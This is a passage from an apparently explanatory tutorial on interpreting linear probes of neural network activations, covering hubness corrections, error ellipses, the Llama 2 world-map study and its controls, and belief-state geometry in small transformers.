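Part of the cause is that distances between points become more similar as the number of dimensions grows. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate this with normally distributed random data. In 300 dimensions, most distances are around 25, and none of the 10,000 they drew is below 20. A point slightly closer than the others to the overall average then becomes the nearest neighbour of many unrelated points. They found such hubs among unrelated short texts when they compared the texts' activations by Euclidean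 distance in five language models.

Regression makes the problem worse. Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving Zero-Shot Learning by Mitigating the Hubness Problem*, fitted a linear map from English word vectors to Italian ones and listed the 20 nearest Italian words for each of 1,500 test words. No word appeared on more than 11 lists when they searched from the true Italian vectors, but when they searched from the mapped English vectors, the most frequent word appeared on 57 lists without a ridge penalty and 40 with one. In a larger set of words, "11/09/2002" was among the 20 nearest neighbours of 110 English words, and the method returned it as the translation of "backwardness".

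Shigeto and colleagues explained this with shrinkage. Suppose three known examples lie on a line at −10, 0 and 10, and the readout shrinks everything to 40%. They decode to −4, 0 and 4, which are all nearest to the example at 0. A readout with only two or three outputs mostly avoids the problem of similar distances, but shrinkage can still make central examples the nearest match too often.

Their solution was to reverse the regression. They predict an activation for each known example from its position in the target space, then choose the example whose prediction is nearest to the actual activation. This shrinks the candidates instead of the queries. In the toy case, the candidates are at −4, 0 and 4, the queries are at −10, 0 and 10, and the candidate nearest each query is the correct one. *Learning a Deep Embedding Model for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) recommends the same direction for a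 neural network that matches images to labels.

Other corrections keep the original readout but penalise hubs. Dinu and colleagues reversed the search, so that a known example matches a decoded vector only if that vector ranks high among all the vectors near the example. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, proposed a score called CSLS:

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

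Here x is a decoded vector and y is a known example. r(y) is the average cosine similarity between y and its nearest decoded vectors, so it is high for a hub. For a given x, r(x) is the same for every candidate y, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Suppose a hub has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with x and the right example has 0.55, while r(y) is 0.58 for the hub and 0.40 for the right example. Leaving out r(x), the hub scores 1.20 − 0.58 = 0.62 and the right example scores 1.10 − 0.40 = 0.70, so the right example now ranks higher.

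The gains vary a lot. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, tested CSLS on emotion words in Korean–English language models. The table shows how often the nearest neighbour was correct on held-out items:

| Correction | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed search (Dinu and colleagues) | English to Italian words | 30.3% | 37.7% |
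| Reversed regression (Shigeto and colleagues) | Images to animal names | 22.6% | 41.3% |
| Reversed regression (Shigeto and colleagues) | French to English words | 0.3% | 36.6% |
| CSLS (Jung and colleagues) | English to Korean words | 39.3% | 41.5% |
| CSLS, 256 principal components (Jung and colleagues) | Korean to English words | 36.1% | 35.7% |

The jump from 0.3% to 36.6% partly reflects a very weak starting point. Shigeto and colleagues searched by Euclidean distance, which is sensitive to shrinkage, while Dinu and colleagues used cosine, which ignores vector length. The results most relevant to language models are from Jung and colleagues, who found that CSLS helped by 0.7 to 2.2 points in seven of eight conditions and hurt slightly in the eighth.

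Some hubs are legitimate. Nielsen and colleagues found that the models' own next-token predictions have strong hubs, such as "the" and the comma, because these tokens are common. On one set of texts, the model Pythia was right 39% of the time when it predicted a hub and 28% of the time when it predicted another token. A reader who sees a name often should therefore check whether it is also often correct.

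### What survives a change of axes

The regression can't show which axes for the target space are right. Suppose we change the axes by replacing every correct answer y with My, where M is an invertible matrix. Refitting then changes W to MW, because Y is the leftmost factor in W = YHᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹, and each decoded vector becomes M times the old one. A statement that depends on the axes therefore needs a separate justification.

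The table shows which statements remain true when the known examples A, B and C move along with the decoded vector:

| Statement about the decoded vector | Rotation or shift | Any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|
| Its first coordinate is 0.7 | Can fail | Can fail |
| It is closer to A than to B | Holds | Can fail |
| It is a third of the way along the line from A to B | Holds | Holds |
| It is inside the triangle ABC | Holds | Holds |

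Distances between a decoded vector and labelled examples need a stated metric, meaning a rule for how much a step along each axis counts. Suppose the decoded vector is at (0, 0), example A is at (3, 0) and example B is at (0, 2). B is nearer, but if we double the unit of the first axis, A moves to (1.5, 0) and becomes the nearer example, although the model has not changed. If the metric changes together with the axes, the distances stay the same. Cosine similarity also needs a stated origin, because shifting all the points changes the angles between them measured from the origin.

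Two readouts with arbitrary axes must be aligned before they can be compared. Conneau and colleagues recommend restricting the alignment to rotations and reflections, which preserve distances and inner products. In a large space, even this restricted alignment can overfit. Jung and colleagues fitted one to 188 English–Korean word pairs, and it matched 99.9% of the training words correctly but only 17.6% of new ones, compared with 41.5% of new ones without the alignment. An alignment therefore needs to be tested on held-out examples, just as a readout does.

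### Error ellipses

A single number for the typical error can hide the fact that a readout is much more accurate in one direction than in another. Suppose that, on held-out positions, the chess readout's errors average zero, with standard deviations of 0.3 squares for the file and 1.2 squares for the rank. If the two errors are uncorrelated, we can measure how surprising an error is with

D² = (file error / 0.3)² + (rank error / 1.2)²

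An error of one square sideways has D = 3.3 and would be rare, while an error of one square forwards has D = 0.8 and is routine, even though both are the same distance on the board.

Errors with the same D lie on an ellipse. If the errors are normally distributed, the ellipse at D = 2.45 contains 95% of them. Here it extends 0.7 squares to either side and 2.9 squares forwards and backwards. Around a decoded vector of (5, 2), it contains e1, e2, e3 and e4 but no square on the d or f files. We can therefore say that the king is on the e-file, probably in the lower half, but not that it is on e2.

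When the errors are correlated, the ellipse is tilted. The general formula is D² = eᵀS⁻¹e, where e is the error vector and S is the covariance matrix of the held-out errors. An invertible change of axes alters e and S in ways that cancel out, so D stays the same. D is therefore better than plain distance for deciding which known examples are plausible.

Using the same error ellipse across the whole space assumes that errors are similar everywhere. The ellipse can be badly wrong for ambiguous inputs. The possible answers for "Paris" form two separate clusters, one in France and one in Texas, so an ellipse centred on the decoded point in the Atlantic would cover a lot of ocean and might leave out Texas. Fitting separate ellipses for different regions helps with uneven errors, but a single ellipse still can't represent two clusters.

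### Readout weights are not the concept's pattern

The parts of an activation with the largest weights in a linear readout are not necessarily where the concept is stored. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They studied brain recordings, but the same mathematics applies to language models.

One published example has two measured numbers and two equally common conditions. The average measurement is (1.5, 0) in one condition and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so only the first number depends on the condition. The noise has variance 1.02 in the first number and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. The best weights for telling the conditions apart are proportional to (1, 2), so the second number gets twice the weight of the first even though it doesn't depend on the condition.

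The second number gets its weight because it tends to go down when the noise in the first goes up, so adding it cancels some of that noise. Adding twice the second number to the first cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 1.02 − 4 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.42 and leaves the difference between the conditions at 3. The correlation between the output and the condition therefore rises from 0.83 to 0.92.

To find what the concept changes in the activation, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into a pattern. In the notation used here, the formula is

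P = Σ_h Wᵀ Σ_y⁻¹

where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of the activations and Σ_y that of the decoded outputs. In the example, Σ_h has the rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), which include the variation between the conditions. Multiplying it by the weights (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0). The variance of the output is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly leaves out the second number.

For one output, the weights and the pattern point the same way if the numbers in the activation are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is unlikely in a language model. The pattern also differs from the pseudoinverse that Diego-Simón and colleagues used to edit activations. In this example, the pseudoinverse is (0.2, 0.4), the smallest change to the activation that raises the output by 1, but it changes the second number, which the concept does not affect.

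A pattern still describes a correlation. If texts about northern places also tend to mention snow, the pattern for latitude will contain some of the pattern for snow. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) warn more generally that decoding models usually can't be interpreted as models of how the brain processes information.

The encoding probe of Shen and colleagues predicts activations from known features and can separate overlapping ones, such as latitude and snow. It measures a feature's contribution by how much the unexplained variance, 1 − R², increases when that feature is removed from the regression. If latitude added nothing once snow was included, removing latitude would leave the unexplained variance unchanged.

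One speech model had extra training to identify speakers. In its top layers, a decoding probe could still recover speech sounds with reasonable accuracy, but removing the speech-sound features from the encoding probe barely changed the fraction of variance left unexplained. Removing speaker identity raised that fraction almost to 1. So a decoded vector can be accurate but describe only a tiny part of the activation's variance.

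The size of each contribution depends on how the researcher represents the feature. When Shen and colleagues reduced their word-meaning features from 100 dimensions to 25, the measured contribution fell to about 57% of its original value. With 10 dimensions, it fell to about 29%. Comparing the same feature across models is therefore safer than ranking different features within one model. The probe is also observational, so it can't show that the model uses a feature.

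### How to report a decoded vector

1. Give the raw output, its units, and the layer and token position it came from. Check whether any mixture of possible answers could produce it.
2. Compare its radius, or its distance from the average, with those of unambiguous held-out examples. This helps to separate ambiguity from shrinkage.
3. Use the held-out errors to draw an ellipse, and list all the known examples inside it. State the metric and the number of candidates.
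4. Check whether the nearest example is a hub by counting how often it comes first for other decoded vectors, and how often it is right.
5. Name at least one mixture of answers that would give the same vector, if there is a plausible one.
6. Describe the position in terms that survive a change of axes, or explain why the chosen axes are meaningful. Use the pattern, not the weights, to describe what changes in the activation.

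For the weekday example, a suitable description would be "The vector points in Tuesday's direction with a radius of 0.62, compared with close to 1 for clear cases. This is consistent with a probable Tuesday or an even split between Monday and Wednesday."

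## How is a readout tested against known examples?

A high score on held-out examples doesn't explain why a readout works. The best-studied case is the map of the world that Gurnee and Tegmark decoded in 2023 from Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They raised and tested a serious objection to their own result, and other researchers have since run more checks on the same data.

### The map of the world in Llama 2

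Gurnee and Tegmark collected six lists of names. The world list came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and included cities, lakes and buildings whose English Wikipedia pages had at least 5,000 views in three years. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model, took the activation at its last token and fitted a ridge readout at every layer. They changed "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state.

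R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The table gives the scores at 60% of the way through the layers of the 70-billion-parameter model. The non-linear readout has one hidden layer of 256 units.

| Names | Number | Target | Linear R² | Non-linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude, longitude | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude, longitude | 0.864 | 0.869 |
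| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude, longitude | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The non-linear readout was hardly better than the linear one in any test. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear readout can decode them. Asking the model for the location before giving the name barely changed the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them.

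The readouts scored lowest on places in New York. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected this because most of the schools, bridges and housing projects on the list are obscure. The score rose from 0.219 in the smallest model to 0.359 in the largest, and they suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

Latitude and longitude are also imperfect targets, and a sphere fits the activations for cities better. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, fitted readouts to two smaller models by minimising distance along the Earth's surface instead of squared error in degrees. For one of the models, GPT-Neo, this separated Chinese and Japanese cities that were mixed on the map produced by the squared-error readout.

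### Proximity error

An error of 500 km matters more on the East Coast of the United States, where it could move a place past several large cities, than in Siberia. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also used a measure that adjusts for how crowded an area is. A place's proximity error is the share of all places whose decoded positions are closer to its true location than its own decoded position is. If 700 of 10,000 places have decoded positions closer to Boston's true location than Boston's own decoded position is, Boston's proximity error is 0.07.

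A perfect readout has a proximity error of 0, and random positions give 0.5 on average. This error depends only on which decoded points are closer, so it can be low even when the whole map has the wrong scale in kilometres.

### Country membership or coordinates?

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the objection that the model may store only which country each place is in. Suppose each country has its own direction in activation space, at right angles to the others. A readout could then give France's direction a weight of 46, Japan's 36 and Brazil's −10, and return the latitude of the middle of the correct country. The model would represent only which country a place is in, and the readout would have learned the geography from the labels, much as a fit can arrange 64 unrelated directions into a chessboard.

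*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gave every place the average coordinates of its country and got an R² of 0.96, higher than any of the Llama 2 readouts. An R² of 0.91 is therefore no evidence that the model locates places within countries.

To test the objection, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the readout without one country's places, decoded those places, and repeated this for each country. They did the same with blocks of the other lists. If the model represented countries as unrelated directions, a readout fitted without Japan would give Japan's direction almost no weight, and all Japanese places would decode to near the middle of the map. The table shows the proximity error for the largest model.

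| Names | Block left out | Block in training set | Block left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

For countries, the error more than doubled to 0.164, still far below the chance level of 0.5. A fairer comparison is with a readout that puts the missing country in the middle of the map. On a round map with evenly spread places, its proximity error would average about 0.29 over all locations. The 0.164 is lower than that too, though by a smaller margin. New York's error of 0.433 is close to chance.

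When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the countries left out of the readout's training data, most were in the right direction relative to the other countries but in the wrong place. They considered this weak evidence that the model has a map in its own coordinates, and that the readout memorises how to convert those coordinates into degrees. A readout trained without labels from Japan would get the conversion slightly wrong there.

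They also pointed out that another explanation could be that the model has features for larger regions, such as "in East Asia", as well as for countries. A readout could then learn the position of East Asia from China and Korea and place Japan in roughly the right area, even if the model had no map.

Leaving out a whole continent removes most of that help. When Barenholtz did this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, both worse than guessing the average. With the Americas left out, the median error in longitude was 152°.

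The latitude failure is better evidence than the longitude failure that the readout relies on regional features. Longitude is not a linear function of position on a globe, so even if the activations contained a perfect globe, a readout fitted on the other continents could easily put the Americas on the wrong side of the world. Latitude is almost a linear function of height along the Earth's axis, so the globe's geometry doesn't explain that failure.

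Barenholtz also checked the order of places within each country, where decoded and true positions had a correlation of only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. He then removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country and fitted a new readout to the rest, which raised the correlations to 0.55 and 0.53. The activations therefore do contain some geography within countries, so the strict version of the objection is wrong. The original readout mostly missed it because differences between countries account for about 96% of the variance in the labels.

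The size of the missing block matters for time as well. Leaving out one century barely affected the readout for historical figures, perhaps because it could interpolate between the centuries on either side. When Barenholtz instead divided the figures into five long periods and left out one at a time, R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19.

### What other controls catch

Block holdout is one of several controls, and each is designed to catch a different error.

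| Control | What changes | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Each example gets another example's answer | A procedure that gives good scores on any labels |
| Control task | Each word gets a random answer, the same wherever it appears | A readout that memorises words |
| Untrained model | Random weights replace the trained ones | Credit for information that was already in the input |
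| New entity types | The training set omits, say, all lakes | A readout that combines a separate code for each type |
| Few principal components | The readout gets only the directions that vary most | A readout that memorises with thousands of weights or relies on faint directions |

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks for part-of-speech tagging. In the ordinary task, a probe labels each word as a singular noun, a past-tense verb and so on. In the control version, every word in the vocabulary gets a fixed random tag, so "run" might always be number 17. A probe can learn the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

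On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A non-linear probe had accuracies of 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two accuracies its selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the non-linear one, so the non-linear probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model.

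Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

Accuracy on a control task depends on how well the activations identify each word, as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which criticises the assumption that only the probe matters, found that accuracy on the task's random tags fell sharply when random weights replaced the model's own.

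Control tasks are of little use for the world map because nearly every name appears only once. A readout can't memorise a random location for a name that wasn't in its training data, so it would fail the control task whatever the model contained.

Testing on an untrained model can show whether a readout's accuracy depends on anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to emotion because they hadn't corrected for making many comparisons. The paper reports a similar result, in which a simple probe on BERT with random weights could predict better than chance whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Random layers can pass on information about which words a text contains, and that is often enough for this prediction.

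Linear probes sometimes score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested a network that designs molecules. Probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, and the scores for every other property differed by at most 0.036. Those scores reflect the network's design and its input, so they are not evidence that it learned chemistry.

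For the world map, Barenholtz measured how much a readout could get from the input alone. The vector for the last token of each name, before any layer had processed it, gave an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude. Averaging the vectors for all the name's tokens gave 0.53 and 0.60. By layer 24, the R² was 0.88 for both. The layers therefore add a lot, but more than half of the final score was available before they ran. (This is not quite an untrained model, because training also sets the input vectors.)

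Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether a readout works on new entity types by leaving one type out of the training data at a time. In the largest model, the proximity error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so cities and natural landmarks seem to share much of their representation. For songs, films and books, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The rank correlation remained high, which suggests that the readout put works of the omitted type in roughly the right order but shifted their dates.

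They also fitted readouts to only the first few principal components of the activations. As they added components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². They concluded that the order of places and dates appears in the directions along which the activations vary most, while converting that order to degrees or years takes more components. The first few components mainly separated types of entity, such as cities from lakes.

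### Predicting the activation from the answer

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* why linear readouts work so well on untrained networks. If a network computes enough random functions of its input, some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth property, so a linear readout can recover that property. To demonstrate this, they passed points in a square through random cosine functions and then through a small network, and tried to recover each point's two coordinates. With about 100 units, the readout was almost perfect even when the network was untrained.

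Regression decoded the coordinates almost perfectly from the activations of three 1,024-unit networks: one untrained, one trained, and one trained with a penalty on large weights. The networks differed when the regression was reversed to predict the activations from the coordinates. The coordinates explained about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's activations, 78% in the trained network's, and 99% in the network trained with the penalty.

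Reverse prediction is a demanding test for a language model. Its activations have to represent many things besides location, so latitude and longitude could explain only a small share of the variance even if the model represented location accurately. Kutluozen and colleagues, whose main experiments used image models, treat a low score as evidence only that the chosen properties don't dominate the activations.

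### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Spelling alone can give away a lot about a place. A name that contains "Iowa's" is in Iowa, and names ending in "-ville" are more common in some countries than others. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points:

- The **floor** is the best R² that a predictor could reach from some simpler information, such as the spelling of the name.
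- The **ceiling** is the best R² that a predictor could reach from everything the model receives.

The gap between them is the headroom. The rescaled score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

An R² of 0.6 gives U = 0.5 if the floor is 0.2 and the ceiling is 1, but U = 0 if the floor is 0.6. U is negative if the probe scores below the floor.

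To build the floor for the map, Garg counted every sequence of two to four characters in each name and trained several kinds of predictor on the counts, using the original training and test sets. He couldn't estimate the ceiling, because predicting a city's location requires knowledge that its name doesn't contain, so he set it to 1. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

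| Names | Floor from spelling | Published R² | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.89 | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 54% |

The claims about the world and the United States hold up well. The claim about New York doesn't, because the published score falls within the floor's 95% confidence interval (0.29–0.37), and the smallest model's score of 0.22 is below that interval. Names in New York often contain a borough or a street number, and larger models may score higher there because they use these clues better. The improvement with size is therefore weak evidence that they are forming a map of the city.

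Garg applied the same method to three other claims:

- **Othello.** The linear black/white/empty readout is below its floor, as described earlier, but the mine/yours/empty one is far above its own.
- **Truth.** Other researchers had found that probes can separate true statements from false ones. For statements comparing two numbers, the wording alone gives an accuracy of 97–99%, so probes tested on those statements show little. But when both were trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording gave 49% and the published probes 97%, which strongly supports the claim.
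- **Users.** Published probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94–98% accuracy. The wording of the conversations gives 92–98%. Two AI models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, had written them to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't settle whether the probed model represents its users.

The ceiling matters most when the data change. Garg also probed the small models mentioned earlier, which combine the results of several studies, for the total precision of the evidence. On a noisier kind of data, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information, not because the models' representation had got worse. The ceiling, which he could calculate exactly here, fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The models still extracted most of the available information, since the share of the headroom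 recovered was 78% on the original data and 82% on the noisier data.

U is only approximate for the published language-model probes. Setting the ceiling to 1 can make a positive U too low, while a weak floor makes it too high. U also depends on which simpler information the researcher chooses, so the researcher should choose it before looking at the probe's score.

Barenholtz's results show how much the choice of floor can matter. He first used static word vectors, which give each word one vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the vectors for the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50–0.59, close to the floor from spelling. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which differ for Paris in France and Paris in Texas, gave 0.79, compared with about 0.89 for the smallest Llama 2 on the same places. Llama 2 therefore recovers about half of the headroom if the floor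 is 0.79, but none if the floor is the country average.

The article vectors have an unfair advantage, because someone has already worked out which place each name refers to. Their decoded positions are also much less precise, with half falling within about 2,450 km of the true location, compared with 760 km for Llama 2. Still, the vectors contain a recognisable map of the world without any network having processed the names.

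### Why word statistics contain circles and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where such maps come from. Methods like word2vec learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. If P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, the excess is

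M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

This is positive when two words appear together more often than chance and negative when they appear together less often. Training approximately chooses the word vectors to bring the inner product of vectors i and j as close as possible to M_ij.

The central assumption is that, when words i and j name months, years or places, M_ij depends only on how far apart these are in time or space. M_ij is then the same for April and May as for October and November. Karkada and colleagues found that this was approximately true of months and years in English Wikipedia.

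A small example shows how this produces a circle. Suppose the excess is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors reproduce all of those values:

| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| Summer | (0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| Autumn | (0.71, −0.71, 0) |
| Winter | (0.71, 0, −0.71) |

For spring and summer, for instance, the inner product is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. Of the three numbers for each season, the first is the same for every season, and the other two place the seasons in order around a circle. The circle comes only from the pattern of which seasons appear together.

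For any number of evenly spaced points on a cycle, the principal components of the vectors are cosine and sine waves. If words further apart on the cycle appear together less often, the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes. The slowest cosine and sine each complete one period over the cycle, so the first two components form a circle.

A timeline has two ends, so its slow waves form an open curve. On a map, the slowest waves vary gradually from one side to the other. Adding several waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear readout can recover the year, latitude or longitude. Karkada and colleagues derived that halving the readout's squared error takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

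The predicted shapes matched those of word vectors trained on Wikipedia. Activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, had similar shapes for months, years and US states. To get the match for states, Karkada and colleagues left out the strongest component of the activations because it separated two-token names from the others.

### Removing the months from each other's company

If the circle of months came only from sentences that mention two months, removing those sentences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues simulated the removal by setting the excess for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together no more often than chance. They then computed new word vectors with 1,000 dimensions.

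The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of the new vectors were close to the values that had been removed.

The information about where each month belongs on the circle came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Many words vary with the season, and together they determine each month's position. Karkada and colleagues recovered the circle using only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, without any statistics relating the months to each other. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

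Similarly, some words that don't state a place's longitude together help to predict it. Barenholtz found that the vectors for names of places further east are closer to those for British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for names of places further west are closer to those for American universities, such as "purdue" and "ucla".

### What this means for world models

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their map as evidence that language models learn coherent representations of the real world instead of a large collection of superficial statistics. The work on word statistics weakens that contrast, because simple statistics can produce a coherent map. A linear readout should find such a map under either hypothesis, so finding one gives little reason to prefer either.

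This doesn't show that language models lack world models. The proofs of Karkada and colleagues apply to word vectors, but language models also use context. In static vectors, for instance, "May" is out of place on the circle of months because it is also a common verb, but in Gemma this distortion fades through the layers when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. A model could also come to answer questions using a map that began as word statistics. Barenholtz doesn't claim that world models are absent, and the largest language model he tested was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Much larger models may do better on missing continents.

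Better evidence would come from cases in which word statistics disagree with the actual geography or timeline. Karkada and colleagues found one in their word vectors for years, where the curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years together. A model with an accurate timeline should have smaller kinks. Barenholtz suggests testing places whose described location conflicts with their name. For example, a prompt could describe a fictional town called New Oslo on the coast of Peru. If the readout at "New Oslo" returns a point near Norway, it reflects the name. If it returns a point near Peru, the model has at least combined the name with the description, which a fixed vector for each word can't do.

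## What does it mean to decode a probability distribution?

People chose the target spaces for maps, calendars and game boards, and a model might divide up the world differently. When a known random process generates the text, probability theory supplies the target space in advance, because the best possible predictor has to track the probabilities of the process's hidden states. Researchers can calculate those probabilities exactly for every input, so the readout's correct output for each activation is a whole probability distribution.

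### Hidden states and beliefs

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random process with a set of internal states. At each step it emits a token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the zero-one-random process, which cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random digit. State S0 always emits 0 and moves to S1. S1 always emits 1 and moves to SR. SR emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S0.

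Someone who knows these rules but starts reading mid-sequence can't be sure of the current state. Their belief state is the list of probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far. Write it as a row vector η, and let T_x be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. When x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

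η′ = ηT_x / (sum of the entries of ηT_x)

Suppose the three states start out equally likely and the first token is 1. S0 can't emit a 1. S1 always does and then moves to SR, which gives SR a weight of 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. SR does so half the time and moves to S0, which gives S0 a weight of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing by the total of 1/2 makes the belief one third S0 and two thirds SR. If a 0 follows, S0 contributes 1/3 to S1, and SR contributes 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 to S0, so the belief is half S0 and half S1. The third token then determines the state, because S0 always emits a 0 and S1 always emits a 1.

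| Tokens so far | S0 | S1 | SR | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The starting belief is at the centre. The belief after observing 1 is two thirds of the way along the edge from S0 to SR, and the belief after observing 1 then 0 is at the midpoint of the edge from S0 to S1. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional simplex.

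Three rows of the table have the same prediction for the next token, but a good predictor still has to distinguish them because they can lead to different predictions for later tokens. For example, if the next token is 0, the token after it must be 1 when the sequence so far is "1, 0", but 0 when the sequence so far is "1, 0, 1".

### A fractal in the activations

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At each step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then emits the letter of the state it is now in 85% of the time and each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time.

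No letter rules out any state, so the observer never becomes certain. If the observer starts out considering all states equally likely, an A raises the probability of the first state to 85%. A second A raises it to 97%, but a B in its place lowers it to 36% and raises the probability of the second state to 59%. Each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle nearer one corner. Repeating this produces copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

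The model was a transformer with four layers, a width of 64 and a context of ten tokens, trained only to predict the next letter. Shai and colleagues then ran it on every possible input and calculated the correct belief for each with the update rule. They used ordinary least squares to fit a linear readout from the final layer's 64 numbers to the three probabilities. The decoded points reproduced the fractal in detail, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

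The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it isn't just a product of the architecture. When Shai and colleagues fitted the readout to 20% of the inputs and decoded the other 80%, the error was about the same. The readout was unlikely to memorise the inputs, because there are 59,049 ten-letter inputs and it has only 65 adjustable numbers per output.

They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as the set of targets but broke its connection with the text. The decoded points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, because the best guess for a randomly assigned belief is the average belief. If a projection from 64 dimensions could produce any shape, the points would still have formed the fractal.

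This is stronger evidence about geometry than the chessboard readout. A fit can arrange 64 unrelated directions into a board, but it can't arrange thousands of unrelated points into a fractal using only 64 dimensions, so the activations must already contain the fractal, perhaps stretched or skewed.

### The model's uncertainty and the readout's

A decoded distribution of 60% and 40% doesn't by itself show that the model is 60% confident. In the shuffled control, the readout gave each state a probability of about one third for every input. These probabilities resulted from training the readout on uninformative labels and were unrelated to the model's confidence.

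The same problem arises with correct labels. Suppose we fit the readout to the true hidden states, written as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), instead of to the beliefs. A least-squares readout approximates the average label for a given activation, and the correct belief is the average of the true states given the tokens. With enough data, the two fits therefore give the same W and c. So the fractal doesn't come from the labels, since labels that mark only the three corners would also produce it. But any activation that carries partial information about the state will decode to intermediate probabilities, whether or not the model tracks beliefs. The evidence that the model tracks beliefs is that the decoded probabilities match the correct ones on each input.

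### Different beliefs, same prediction

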